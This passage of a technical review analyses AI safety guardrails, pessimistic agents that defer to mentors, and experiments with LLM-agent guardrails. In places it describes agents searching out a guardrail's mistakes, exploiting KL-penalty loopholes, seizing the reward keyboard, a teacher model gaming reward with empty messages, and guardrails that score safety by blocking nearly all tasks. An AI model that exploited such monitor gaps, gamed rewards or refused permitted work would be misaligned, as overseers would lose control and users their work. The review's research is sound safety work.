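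Checking several steps ahead helps, but the horizon may still be too short. Jansen and colleagues' shield checked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man, where the player has to avoid ghosts. With one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With four ghosts in a much larger maze, the player won no games even with the shield, because ten steps were not enough to avoid being surrounded.

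The choice of default also affects how useful the system is. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several defaults for a robot. Holding still lowered the task success rate by about 0.3 compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. Two methods that changed the planned movement as little as possible raised the hazard rate by 0.09 to 0.33 compared with retreating, without significantly improving success.

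A system can also have several defaults. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot first tries a braking manoeuvre that its designers have checked in advance for every state in its operating range. If necessary, it returns to the last state in which some action was acceptable, then searches through more proposals, and finally asks a human to take control. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot reaches each stage, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops is not useful.

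### How small risks add up

Even with a perfectly safe default, every allowed action may carry some risk. A refusal threshold of 0.1 allows a series of actions that each have a harm probability of 0.1. Bengio and colleagues calculate that over 25 such steps, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 percent.

We can derive a general limit from the bound for sequential data. Suppose the guardrail allows at most T actions. Harm can happen in two ways. Either the cautious bound is too low at some point, which has probability at most δ, or an action causes harm although its bound was correct, which has probability at most C for each action. Therefore,

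P(at least one harm) ≤ δ + T × C

The actions need not be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The total includes C once per action but the failure probability δ only once, because the bound holds at all times simultaneously. If the default is not perfectly safe, each use of it adds its own probability of harm.

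To keep the total below 1 percent over 10,000 actions with δ = 0.005, C must be at most 0.005/10,000, or 5 × 10^-7. Lowering δ to 0.0001 raises the permitted C to 9.9 × 10^-7, but no choice of δ can raise it above one in a million. Lowering δ has little downside, but a C this low is very restrictive. The guardrail has to refuse any action to which even one plausible hypothesis assigns a harm probability of more than about one in a million, so it would allow few ordinary warehouse tasks.

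A fixed threshold is also wasteful if most actions are much safer than C requires. The guardrail could instead start with a risk budget of, say, 0.005, subtract the cautious bound of each action it allows, and refuse any action whose bound exceeds the remainder. The probability of harm is then at most δ + 0.005, however many actions the agent takes. *ProSh* (2025) similarly gives a learning agent a risk budget that it carries from one state to the next. *RECREG* proves that the total risk stays within a given limit if the limits for the individual steps add up to no more than that limit. For an agent that runs forever, the step limits have to shrink. Limits of 0.005/(n(n + 1)) for the nth action add up to 0.005, but the 10,000th action gets only 5 × 10^-11.

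Guardrails that ignore past risk can allow a dangerous sequence of actions. Jansen and colleagues judge each action by assuming that the agent will make the safest choices afterwards, but note that a series of bad choices may still lead to harm with high probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore tracks the agent's history. Its optimistic shield allows the agent's choices until the accumulated risk passes a threshold, while its pessimistic shield overrides them until the agent has accumulated enough safety.

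### Agents that search for approval

An agent whose proposal is refused will usually try another. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a guardrail that briefly explains each refusal, and the agent then revises its proposal. This helps a well-meaning agent correct its mistakes, but it also gives a badly behaved one hints and further attempts.

An agent that looks for high reward among the approved actions will favour the guardrail's mistakes if dangerous actions tend to earn more reward, even if the agent intends no deception. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous but more profitable than all the others. The guardrail passes the 9,900 harmless plans and, by mistake, one dangerous plan. A plan drawn at random from those that pass has about a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, but an agent that takes the most profitable one always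 chooses the dangerous plan. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find such loopholes.

An exact cautious bound covers every context at once, so the agent can examine a billion plans without making the bound more likely to fail.

The true hypothesis must still account for what the agent knows. Suppose one of two identical drums contains acid, and opening that one injures someone with probability 0.1. For anyone who doesn't know which drum it is, the probability of injury from opening either one is 0.05. If the agent has seen the contents and deliberately opens the drum of acid, the probability is 0.1. A hypothesis that ignores the agent's knowledge is false in this case, so the theorem does not guarantee that its estimate is high enough.

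An approximate bound may be accurate for almost all actions and still fail on the one the agent finds. A safety margin helps only if it is larger than the error on that action. Guarantees based on calibration data have a similar weakness. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) proves a limit on average harm for a system that switches to a safe fallback when its usual policy looks too risky. Like Feng and colleagues' method for phone agents, this guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. An action that an agent picked out of 10,000 because it passes the risk check is not exchangeable with those examples.

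### Comparing an answer with silence

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses the posterior average instead of a maximum over hypotheses. It withholds a predictor's answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit, compared with giving no answer. Designers set this limit low enough to allow for the predictor's errors.

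The calculation treats publishing a forecast as an action that can change the world. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause customers to withdraw their money. The design therefore requires a number that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

For rare harms, a change in log-odds measures the relative change in risk. An increase of 0.69 roughly doubles a risk of one in a million or 0.01, but it raises a risk of 0.2 only to 0.33. The guardrail subtracts the background risk, so it does not withhold an answer just because the situation is already dangerous, as it might with a fixed threshold C.

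This comparison assumes that silence is the cautious choice. That may be false if, for example, a doctor urgently needs to know the antidote to a poison. Bengio and colleagues write that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail for an agent's actions needs a conservative default.

### Safety over a whole deployment

The limit on each answer does not limit the total effect of many answers. Suppose the risk of harm starts at 0.001, and each of 100 answers raises its log-odds by 0.1. The first answer raises the risk only to 0.0011, and a limit of 0.2 on the change in log-odds per answer allows all 100. Together they raise the log-odds by 10, which brings the risk to about 0.96. A ceiling of 0.1 on the risk itself would have stopped the sequence at the 48th answer.

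Bengio and colleagues therefore set another limit, A_safe, on how much the whole deployment may increase the log-odds of harm compared with never answering. They assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within this limit, a condition they call *guardrail adequacy*, and stress that this does not follow from the rule for individual answers. If the effects of the answers are additive, designers can divide A_safe among the answers, for example by allowing each of 100 answers 0.01 when A_safe is 1. Designers would have to show for each deployment how the effects combine.

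With this assumption, a predictor that gets ever closer to the posterior eventually becomes safe to deploy. The paper's main theorem concerns the predictors that training might produce before then. A predictor is dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed A_safe. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share.

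Bengio and colleagues argue that this product is small for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that can gradually damage its users' mental health only if the guardrail approves 100 harmful turns for each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^-20,000. This calculation is only an illustration, since the theorem does not assume independence. But a chatbot that searches for turns the guardrail will approve can choose the ones on which the predictor is already wrong, so the mistakes do not have to coincide by chance. The paper leaves such adversarial queries out of scope.

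### What the 2026 guardrail gains and gives up

The 2026 guardrail doesn't require searching for the most pessimistic hypothesis or guessing the true hypothesis's prior weight. It is also much less prone to overcaution, because an improbable hypothesis that predicts disaster hardly changes the average. However, the guardrail allows the disaster if that hypothesis is true.

The 2025 bound limits the true probability of harm if its assumptions hold. In the 2026 theorem, however, a deployment counts as safe if it is safe according to the posterior, even if the posterior is wrong.

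The 2026 argument covers only harm that arises because the predictor has developed hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, tampering with the data or the prior, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. It also excludes errors caused by too little data or computing power, though the 2025 bound directly addresses those caused by too little data.

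LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists similar exclusions but recommends using the predictor to monitor the most advanced AI systems and block their harmful actions. Those systems may be able to search for the predictor's mistakes, a case the theorem does not cover.

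## Agents that plan for the worst plausible model and ask for help

A guardrail can only veto what another agent proposes, and that agent may search for the guardrail's mistakes. Another approach is to make the agent itself cautious, which leaves no separate check to get around. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that judges each of its plans by the worst plausible outcome and hands some decisions to a mentor.

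### The pessimistic agent

At each step, the agent considers only its *top set*, the most probable world models that together cover more than a share β of the posterior. The *value* V(π, τ) of a plan π under a model τ is the expected future reward, with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent follows the plan that achieves the *pessimistic value*:

maximum over all plans π of [minimum over τ in the top set of V(π, τ)]

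Suppose the warehouse agent has two plans for the poorly labelled chemicals. The table gives each plan's value under each hypothesis, with the hypotheses' posterior probabilities in brackets.

| Plan | Inert (0.6) | Irritant (0.3) | Explosive (0.1) | Average | Worst, β = 0.95 | Worst, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store together | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Separate rooms | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

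With β = 0.95, the agent stores the chemicals in separate rooms. With β = 0.8, the top set leaves out the explosive hypothesis, so the agent stores them together, as it would if it averaged over the hypotheses.

A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it needs another source of information. At each step, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor's policy from its posteriors, and calculates the value of following that policy in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. If the pessimistic value is 0.6 and the sampled value is 0.9, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever the pessimistic value is zero, because every plan then has a worst case with no reward.

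### Matching the mentor

The theorems assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy belong to countable classes and have positive prior weights. They also assume that real rewards stay above some small positive number, so that only false models predict a reward of zero.

These assumptions support the earlier result that the top set's predictions about the agent's actual policy eventually match the truth. Either a model's predictions converge to the true ones or its posterior weight falls to zero. The limiting weights sum to one, so the top set eventually contains only models whose predictions converge this way.

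Cohen and Hutter use this to prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's. If the mentor's policy stayed better by a fixed amount, the agent would keep deferring with a probability that did not shrink. It would then learn what the mentor's policy leads to, and the pessimistic value of copying that policy would rise until the agent preferred it. The probability of deferring tends to zero because the agent eventually has no plausible reason to expect much more reward from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter do not give a rate of convergence for either result.

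The comparison also starts from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can make an irreparable mistake and still count as successful under this kind of standard, provided that it then does as well as possible. A guarantee against such mistakes requires a separate theorem.

### Why the agent respects precedent

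That theorem applies to any event E that has not happened before, such as an explosion at the plant. With high probability, the agent will never be the first to cause E, although the mentor might be. Designers do not have to describe E or even be able to recognise it. The class must contain every world model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and it must be possible to check within those limits whether an action causes E.

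The proof uses the same false twin as before, which predicts zero reward forever once E happens. Until E happens, the twin's posterior is a fixed fraction c of the truth's. By the same supermartingale argument as in the bound for sequential data, the truth's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior weight, so the twin's posterior is unlikely to fall far either. As long as the twin's posterior stays above 1 − β, the twin must be in the top set, because the models outside the set have a combined posterior below 1 − β.

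When the twin is in the top set, any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of zero. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the pessimistic value is zero and the agent defers.

The earlier limit on the probability of failure, (1 − β)/(cP(i*)), determines how high β must be. If the true model has a prior weight of one half and E takes 20 bits to describe, 1 − β must be below about 5 × 10^-9 to keep that probability below 1 percent. The same β covers every event with a twin at least as probable. The separate failure probabilities don't need to be added up, because each proof fails only if the true model's posterior falls too low.

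One such event is the agent taking an action that the mentor would never take. If this can be checked within the computational limits, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action tends to zero as β approaches 1.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that pessimism could discourage an agent from taking control of its own reward. An agent that averages over its world models might seize the keyboard on which its operators type the reward, to test whether reward depends on the number entered or on the operators' satisfaction. A pessimistic agent would value this plan no more highly than the reward expected under the satisfaction model, which is low because seizing the keyboard would displease the operators.

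### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The 2021 learner of Cohen and colleagues tries to act as a demonstrator would, and has no rewards to maximise. It keeps a plausible set of models of the demonstrator, using the same ranking test with threshold α as the harm bound for sequential data. The probability that it takes an action a by itself is

minimum over π in the plausible set of π(a)

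These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability, θ, to ask the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives both 0.5. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it without asking.

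The true model of the demonstrator stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/P(π*), where P(π*) is its prior weight. While it does, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given action without asking for help than the demonstrator is to choose that action.

In the travel-agency example, clients dropped the agency if the recommendations they received became more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under their own. A single restaurant without a Michelin star was enough to lose a client who always wanted starred restaurants. With α = 10^-14, the imitator still kept every client, and it asked about 487 questions, on only about 4 percent of the roughly 12,300 steps when a client wanted a recommendation. After 1,000 steps in one run, the most probable model gave one recommendation a probability of 0.22, but other plausible models ranged from 0.11 to 0.44,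 so the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11.

The theorems promise much less than this. They limit the expected sum of θ³ over all time to

A × (24/P(π*) + 12) / α³

where A is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must tend to zero, but the imitator may still ask infinitely often. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be only about 2.6, while the number of questions would grow roughly as 2√t. For the travel agency with equal prior weights, the limit is about 2 × 10^50. Since θ³ is at most 1, this gives no information about the first 2 × 10^50 steps.

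Another theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event that the demonstrator would rarely cause. The bound falls as the event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 100 steps, a prior weight of 0.1 and α = 0.005, the bound drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^-14,900, so in practice the theorem covers only events that the demonstrator would never cause.

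### Staying close to an average

Developers often restrain a language model during reinforcement learning by penalising its KL divergence from a *base model* that predicts text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty is unreliable if the base model is a posterior average over models of a trusted demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator would never disconnect an alarm, but a model with a posterior of 0.001 predicts that they would disconnect it in a situation that has never come up. The averaged imitator then gives disconnection a probability of 0.001. An agent that always disconnects the alarm in that situation is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, from the averaged imitator, although it is infinitely far from the demonstrator. A penalty that allows 10 nats would not stop it.

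The main theorem generalises this. For every model of the demonstrator, a large class also contains a version that behaves the same until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. If the change takes 30 bits to describe, this version has at least 2^-30 times the weight of the original until the event happens. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward, with a total penalty of at most 30 bits (about 21 nats) over its whole life.

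More demonstrations help very little. They rule out twins whose events have already happened, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a language model to play a teacher, with a higher reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. With a limit of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages, which led to empty replies with a neutral score. With a limit of 10 nats, it moved partly towards this behaviour. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing.

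The proposed remedy is to replace the average with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives an action. If the true model is in the plausible set, this minimum is never higher than the demonstrator's own probability, so an agent within 10 nats of the minimum is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the alarm example, one plausible model gives disconnection a probability of zero, so the minimum is zero and disconnection is ruled out.

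The disadvantage is that the agent has to ask for help when no policy is close enough to the minimum. There is also no known practical way to calculate the minimum for a large model. The researchers suggest that an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation.

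### What a mentor can fix

A mentor can make the agent less overcautious by taking actions the agent would not risk, such as opening the valve in the chemical plant. But this works only for actions the mentor takes. If the mentor never opens the valve, the false twin remains plausible and the agent leaves the valve shut.

The mentor needs to know what to do, but not why it is safe. Cohen and Hutter contrast the mentor with a supervisor who watches an agent and steps in when it seems dangerous. Such a supervisor may fail to recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never have come up with it themselves.

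The agent can ask for help very many times. Suppose β is set, as in the earlier calculation, to protect against events of 20 bits, under a prior that halves with each bit. One false twin predicts that all rewards will end at step 10,000 whatever the agent does. Specifying this twin takes about 14 bits for the number and perhaps ten more for the rest, so it is in the top set. At step 10,000, every plan has a worst-case value of zero and the agent has to defer. Nearly every earlier step has a similar twin, so the mentor must choose almost all of the first 10,000 actions.

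Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that some problems need constant supervision. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 0.000025. The safe action in one section gives no clue about the others. An agent that asks a mentor 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then about one in 77,000, although the mentor would never cause one.

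The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm follows a learned policy in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. As runs get longer, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero. The method needs no prior over world models, but it depends on a reliable measure of similarity. For example, if pressure makes the valve explode, two situations that differ only in pressure must count as different.

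The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor would from the same starting point, so an early disaster counts against the agent. The number of questions the agent asks in T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would require the agent to ask about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten.

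All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. A mentor's mistake also permanently weakens the pessimistic agent's protection, because an event that has happened once is no longer unprecedented.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds the regret of an agent that occasionally delegates to an advisor, even in environments with traps. According to Plaut and colleagues, the agent can approach the best possible reward with an imperfect advisor, as long as the advisor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

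Even a mentor who makes no mistakes can trigger an event that the agent has set up. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and an observer eventually becomes 99 percent sure that the choices are biased. The observer reaching that level of confidence is an unprecedented event, so if β is high enough, the precedent theorem implies that the agent probably does not take the final step that causes it. The mentor must therefore take that step, by tossing the coin and getting heads. If the event were dangerous, a mentor would need to recognise how close the agent had brought the system to it.

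### Worst-case planning in control engineering

Engineers also plan for the worst plausible model, usually with much more knowledge of the system. In a *robust Markov decision process*, each action in each state has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible probabilities for the next state. The planner calculates

V(s) = maximum over a of [r(s, a) + γ × minimum over p in 𝒫(s, a) of (sum over s' of p(s') × V(s'))]

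where r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later rewards. This is practical because the planner finds the worst probabilities separately for each state and action, without searching through complete world models.

A planner that chooses the worst case separately for each step can be more pessimistic than Cohen and Hutter's agent. Suppose a robot crosses two bridges. One is sound, the other collapses with probability 0.1, and nobody knows which is which. The risk of the whole journey is 0.1 whichever bridge is unsound, but this planner treats both as unsound and calculates a risk of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19.

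Cohen and Hutter object that this research assumes approximate knowledge of the probabilities for every state. An agent could learn those probabilities from data only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

*Control barrier functions* apply a similar idea to machines that move continuously. The designer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. A filter limits how fast h may fall as it approaches zero, so the machine never crosses the boundary.

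*Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions* (Leung and Paré, 2025) extends this to machines whose energy function must be learned from data. Engineers know how the parts connect and where friction acts, but not how much energy each state stores. The method takes the worst case over a range of plausible energies, and separately over plausible directions of motion. The filter then changes the planned control signal as little as possible.

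Suppose a machine's energy must stay below 1, and the estimate for one state is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the method allows a 5 percent chance of error in the energy at that state, the worst case is about 1.04 and the filter treats the state as unsafe. Allowing a 50 percent chance lowers the worst case to about 0.92, so the filter treats the state as safe. These calculations have simple formulas, unlike the search for a pessimistic world model.

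Leung and Paré learned the energy function of a simulated mass on a spring from 25 noisy observations. The original controller broke limits on both position and energy, while the filter kept the system well inside them. In repeated tests, violations became rarer with more training data.

The probability of staying safe is at least 1 minus the sum of the allowed error probabilities for energy and motion. But this is a posterior probability, so it depends on the prior being right, whereas the precedent theorem holds for any true environment in the class, as long as that environment has a high enough prior weight. The proof also assumes that every state has a control signal that satisfies the safety limits, so the filter never has to ask for help.

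## What experiments have measured

Bengio and colleagues tested their two harm bounds on a simulated gambling machine that explodes if it pays out too much. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test in a large AI system of a guardrail that uses the highest harm estimate among plausible world models. The evidence from larger systems is about related methods, namely guardrails that act on a single prediction and agents that learn pessimistically from recorded data.

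### The exploding bandit

The experiment uses a ten-armed *bandit*, a standard test problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between arms with unknown average rewards. At the start of each episode, the simulation gives each arm a random subset of the ten possible features and gives each feature a weight of 0 or 1. The agent can see the features but not the weights. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that have a weight of 1, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of weights is a hypothesis with a prior weight of 1/1,024, and the system calculates the posteriors exactly.

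Harm occurs when a reward exceeds a limit, making the machine explode and ending the episode. Bengio and colleagues set this limit at about 4.1, which is the best arm's mean reward averaged over possible episodes. An arm with a mean reward of 2 explodes on about 1.7 percent of pulls, compared with 13 percent for a mean of 3 and 45 percent for a mean of 4. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

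The agent chooses partly at random but favours arms it rates highly under its posterior. Its choices depend on earlier rewards, so the data are sequential. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail refuses all ten arms.

The experiment compared four guardrails. Each blocks an arm if the guardrail's harm estimate exceeds C. One uses the true harm probability, which would be unavailable in practice. The others use the posterior average, the largest-product rule for i.i.d. data, and the cautious bound for sequential data at several values of α. The largest-product rule has no guarantee here, because the data are not i.i.d. and different weights can produce identical rewards. The next table gives the results, averaged over 10,000 episodes.

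| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True harm probability | Almost none at low C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Posterior average | None at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than with the truth |
| Cautious bound, α near 0 | Few, even at higher C | Low |
| Cautious bound, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average |
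| Cautious bound, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Largest-product rule | Few | Low |

The reward starts to fall in the fifth row because early explosions leave the agent less time to earn it. Even the guardrail that uses the true world model allows many explosions at C = 0.1, because small risks add up over 25 steps.

Bengio and colleagues report no value of α at which the cautious bound was clearly better than the average. Setting α low prevented explosions mainly by blocking almost every action.

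### Why the cautious rules refused so much

A calculation for the first step shows how severe the problem is. Before the agent has received any reward, all 1,024 hypotheses are equally probable, and any α low enough for the theorem keeps all of them in the plausible set. The cautious bound then comes from the hypothesis that all ten weights are 1, which makes an arm's average reward equal to its number of features.

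With C = 0.1, the guardrail therefore allows only arms with two features or fewer. In about 57 percent of episodes no arm qualifies, so the episode ends before the agent acts. The largest-product rule gives the same estimates at this step because the posteriors are all equal, which is why it was about as cautious as the guardrail. The posterior average allows arms with up to four features, and fewer than 1 percent of episodes end immediately.

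The hypothesis behind these refusals is easy to refute by pulling arms, unlike the false hypothesis that predicts an explosion if anyone opens the valve. If an arm has five features and a true average reward of 2, each pull gives 4.5 nats of evidence against the hypothesis on average. But if the guardrail refuses every arm, the agent gets no evidence.

### How often the bound held

A second test measured how often the cautious bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions to end them early. With these prior weights, the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This is about 90 percent for α = 0.0001, but the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001.

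At larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem requires, but most of the overestimates were for relatively safe actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. A guardrail with a high α can therefore have a good overall record and still underestimate the risk of the more dangerous actions.

At the first step, with α = 0.1, the plausible set contains only ten of the 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which ten. So the set contains the true hypothesis only about 1 percent of the time.

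The experiment's conditions favour the theory. The hypothesis class is small and contains the truth, the designers know the truth's prior weight, and the computer can check every hypothesis. The agent does not search for the guardrail's mistakes. The class also contains no hypotheses of disaster that ordinary data cannot refute, so overcaution could be worse in a realistic class. We can therefore learn little from the results about guardrails that have to search a large class or whose hypotheses are all wrong.

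### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Cohen and colleagues' restaurant imitator was also a toy problem. In 2026, LawZero still described its guardrail as a future use of its predictor. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies a worst case to language models during training, using the lowest reward in an ensemble, but does not use it to check actions at run time.

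*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest large-scale evidence. It tests guardrails in which a language model serves as the world model and predicts the consequences of each proposed action. The guardrail uses one prediction per action, so the study tests whether vetoes based on predictions work, but not whether using the worst of several predictions helps.

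The agents worked in two environments. HarnessAudit has digital office tasks with rules about tools, files and private information, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. In each environment, the agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could request and were free to ignore, or with a guardrail that checked their actions and sent risky ones back for revision. The next table gives the results for HarnessAudit. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score measures how well the agents followed the rules.

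| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional | Safety, guardrail | Completion, no predictions | Completion, guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

In the digital tasks, the guardrail improved safety for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points, but task completion fell for three of them. It did less well in the household tasks, where the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini but fell for the other three agents, most sharply for GLM, from 28 to 21 percent. With the guardrail, the models also had to process about six times as much text in the digital tasks and about three times as much in the household tasks.

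Optional predictions helped much less. Agents requested one in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and in at most 16 percent of household tasks. In the digital tasks, they changed their next action after about nine in ten predictions, but unsafe actions became safe at most 20 percent of the time.

One reason for the mixed results is that the predictions often missed danger. Zhao and colleagues compared seven models' predictions with recorded outcomes up to six actions ahead. Several models were fairly accurate overall but detected few of the risky actions, especially beyond the first step. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 5 percent of actions are risky, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95 percent accurate but useless as a guardrail, because it detects none of the risky ones.

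A guardrail can detect a danger and still allow it, as happened in one simulated household task. An agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, and the guardrail allowed the action because its refusal threshold was 0.7. The run then failed its safety check. With the same prediction, a threshold of 0.1 would have stopped the agent.

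### High safety scores from doing nothing

Zhao and colleagues also altered the predictions before the guardrail used them. When they reversed the risk judgements, so that safe actions looked dangerous and dangerous ones looked safe, Qwen's safety score rose from 85 to 90, but its task completion score fell from 82 to 14. Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety and 5 on task completion. A guardrail can score well on safety by preventing the agent from completing its tasks, as with a low α in the exploding bandit.

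In another test, the researchers replaced the explanation of each risk with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The researchers take this as evidence that safety gains do not depend on the content of predictions. This evidence is limited because the yes-or-no risk judgements were left intact, and the guardrail could still use those judgements to block actions.

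The researchers replaced predictions with observed results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, but this did not solve the problem either. Gemini's safety score rose from 72 to 82 and its completion score rose slightly, but the other two agents tested this way did no better than with ordinary predictions. An action can pass such a check and still lead to a violation several steps later.

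A separate experiment in *agent-risk* shows how loose a valid worst-case limit can be for AI agents. For 1,200 episodes, the existing log established only that the probability of harm was between 0.023 and 0.422. Running the 485 continuations missing from the log put it at 0.029, so the upper limit was valid but more than 14 times the measured value. This was a worst case over missing records, which could be collected, rather than over world models.

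### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The most extensive tests of pessimism come from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns to act from a fixed set of recorded data, without trying actions during training. Many offline methods assume the worst about actions that the data do not cover. These methods resemble Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but researchers usually measure how much reward the trained agents earn rather than how much harm they avoid.

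*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains the advantage of pessimism with a bandit. Suppose the data give a valid lower limit R⁻(a) on the true average reward R(a) of every arm a. The pessimistic rule picks the arm â with the highest lower limit. If a* is the best arm, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The first step holds because R⁻(â) is a lower limit on R(â), and the second because â has the highest lower limit. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.8 and a lower limit of 0.7, the agent loses at most 0.1 per pull on average, however poor the data on the other arms are. An agent that picks the arm with the highest estimated reward could choose a bad arm that was tried only twice and happened to do well.

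This protection helps little if the data barely cover the best action. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-armed bandit. The data contain many pulls of one arm, which gives a reward half the time, and none of the other. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always chooses the familiar arm. An agent that averages over hypotheses tries the other arm briefly and keeps whichever is better. It loses a little reward if the new arm is worse but gains much more if the new arm is good. This comparison assumes that a bad pull loses only a little reward, which would not hold if the unknown arm could destroy the agent.

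Ni and colleagues then built a system that averages over 100 learned world models and measured the effect of adding a penalty wherever the models disagree. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running, D4RL data | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
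| Simulated walking and running, NeoRL data | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robot arm | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

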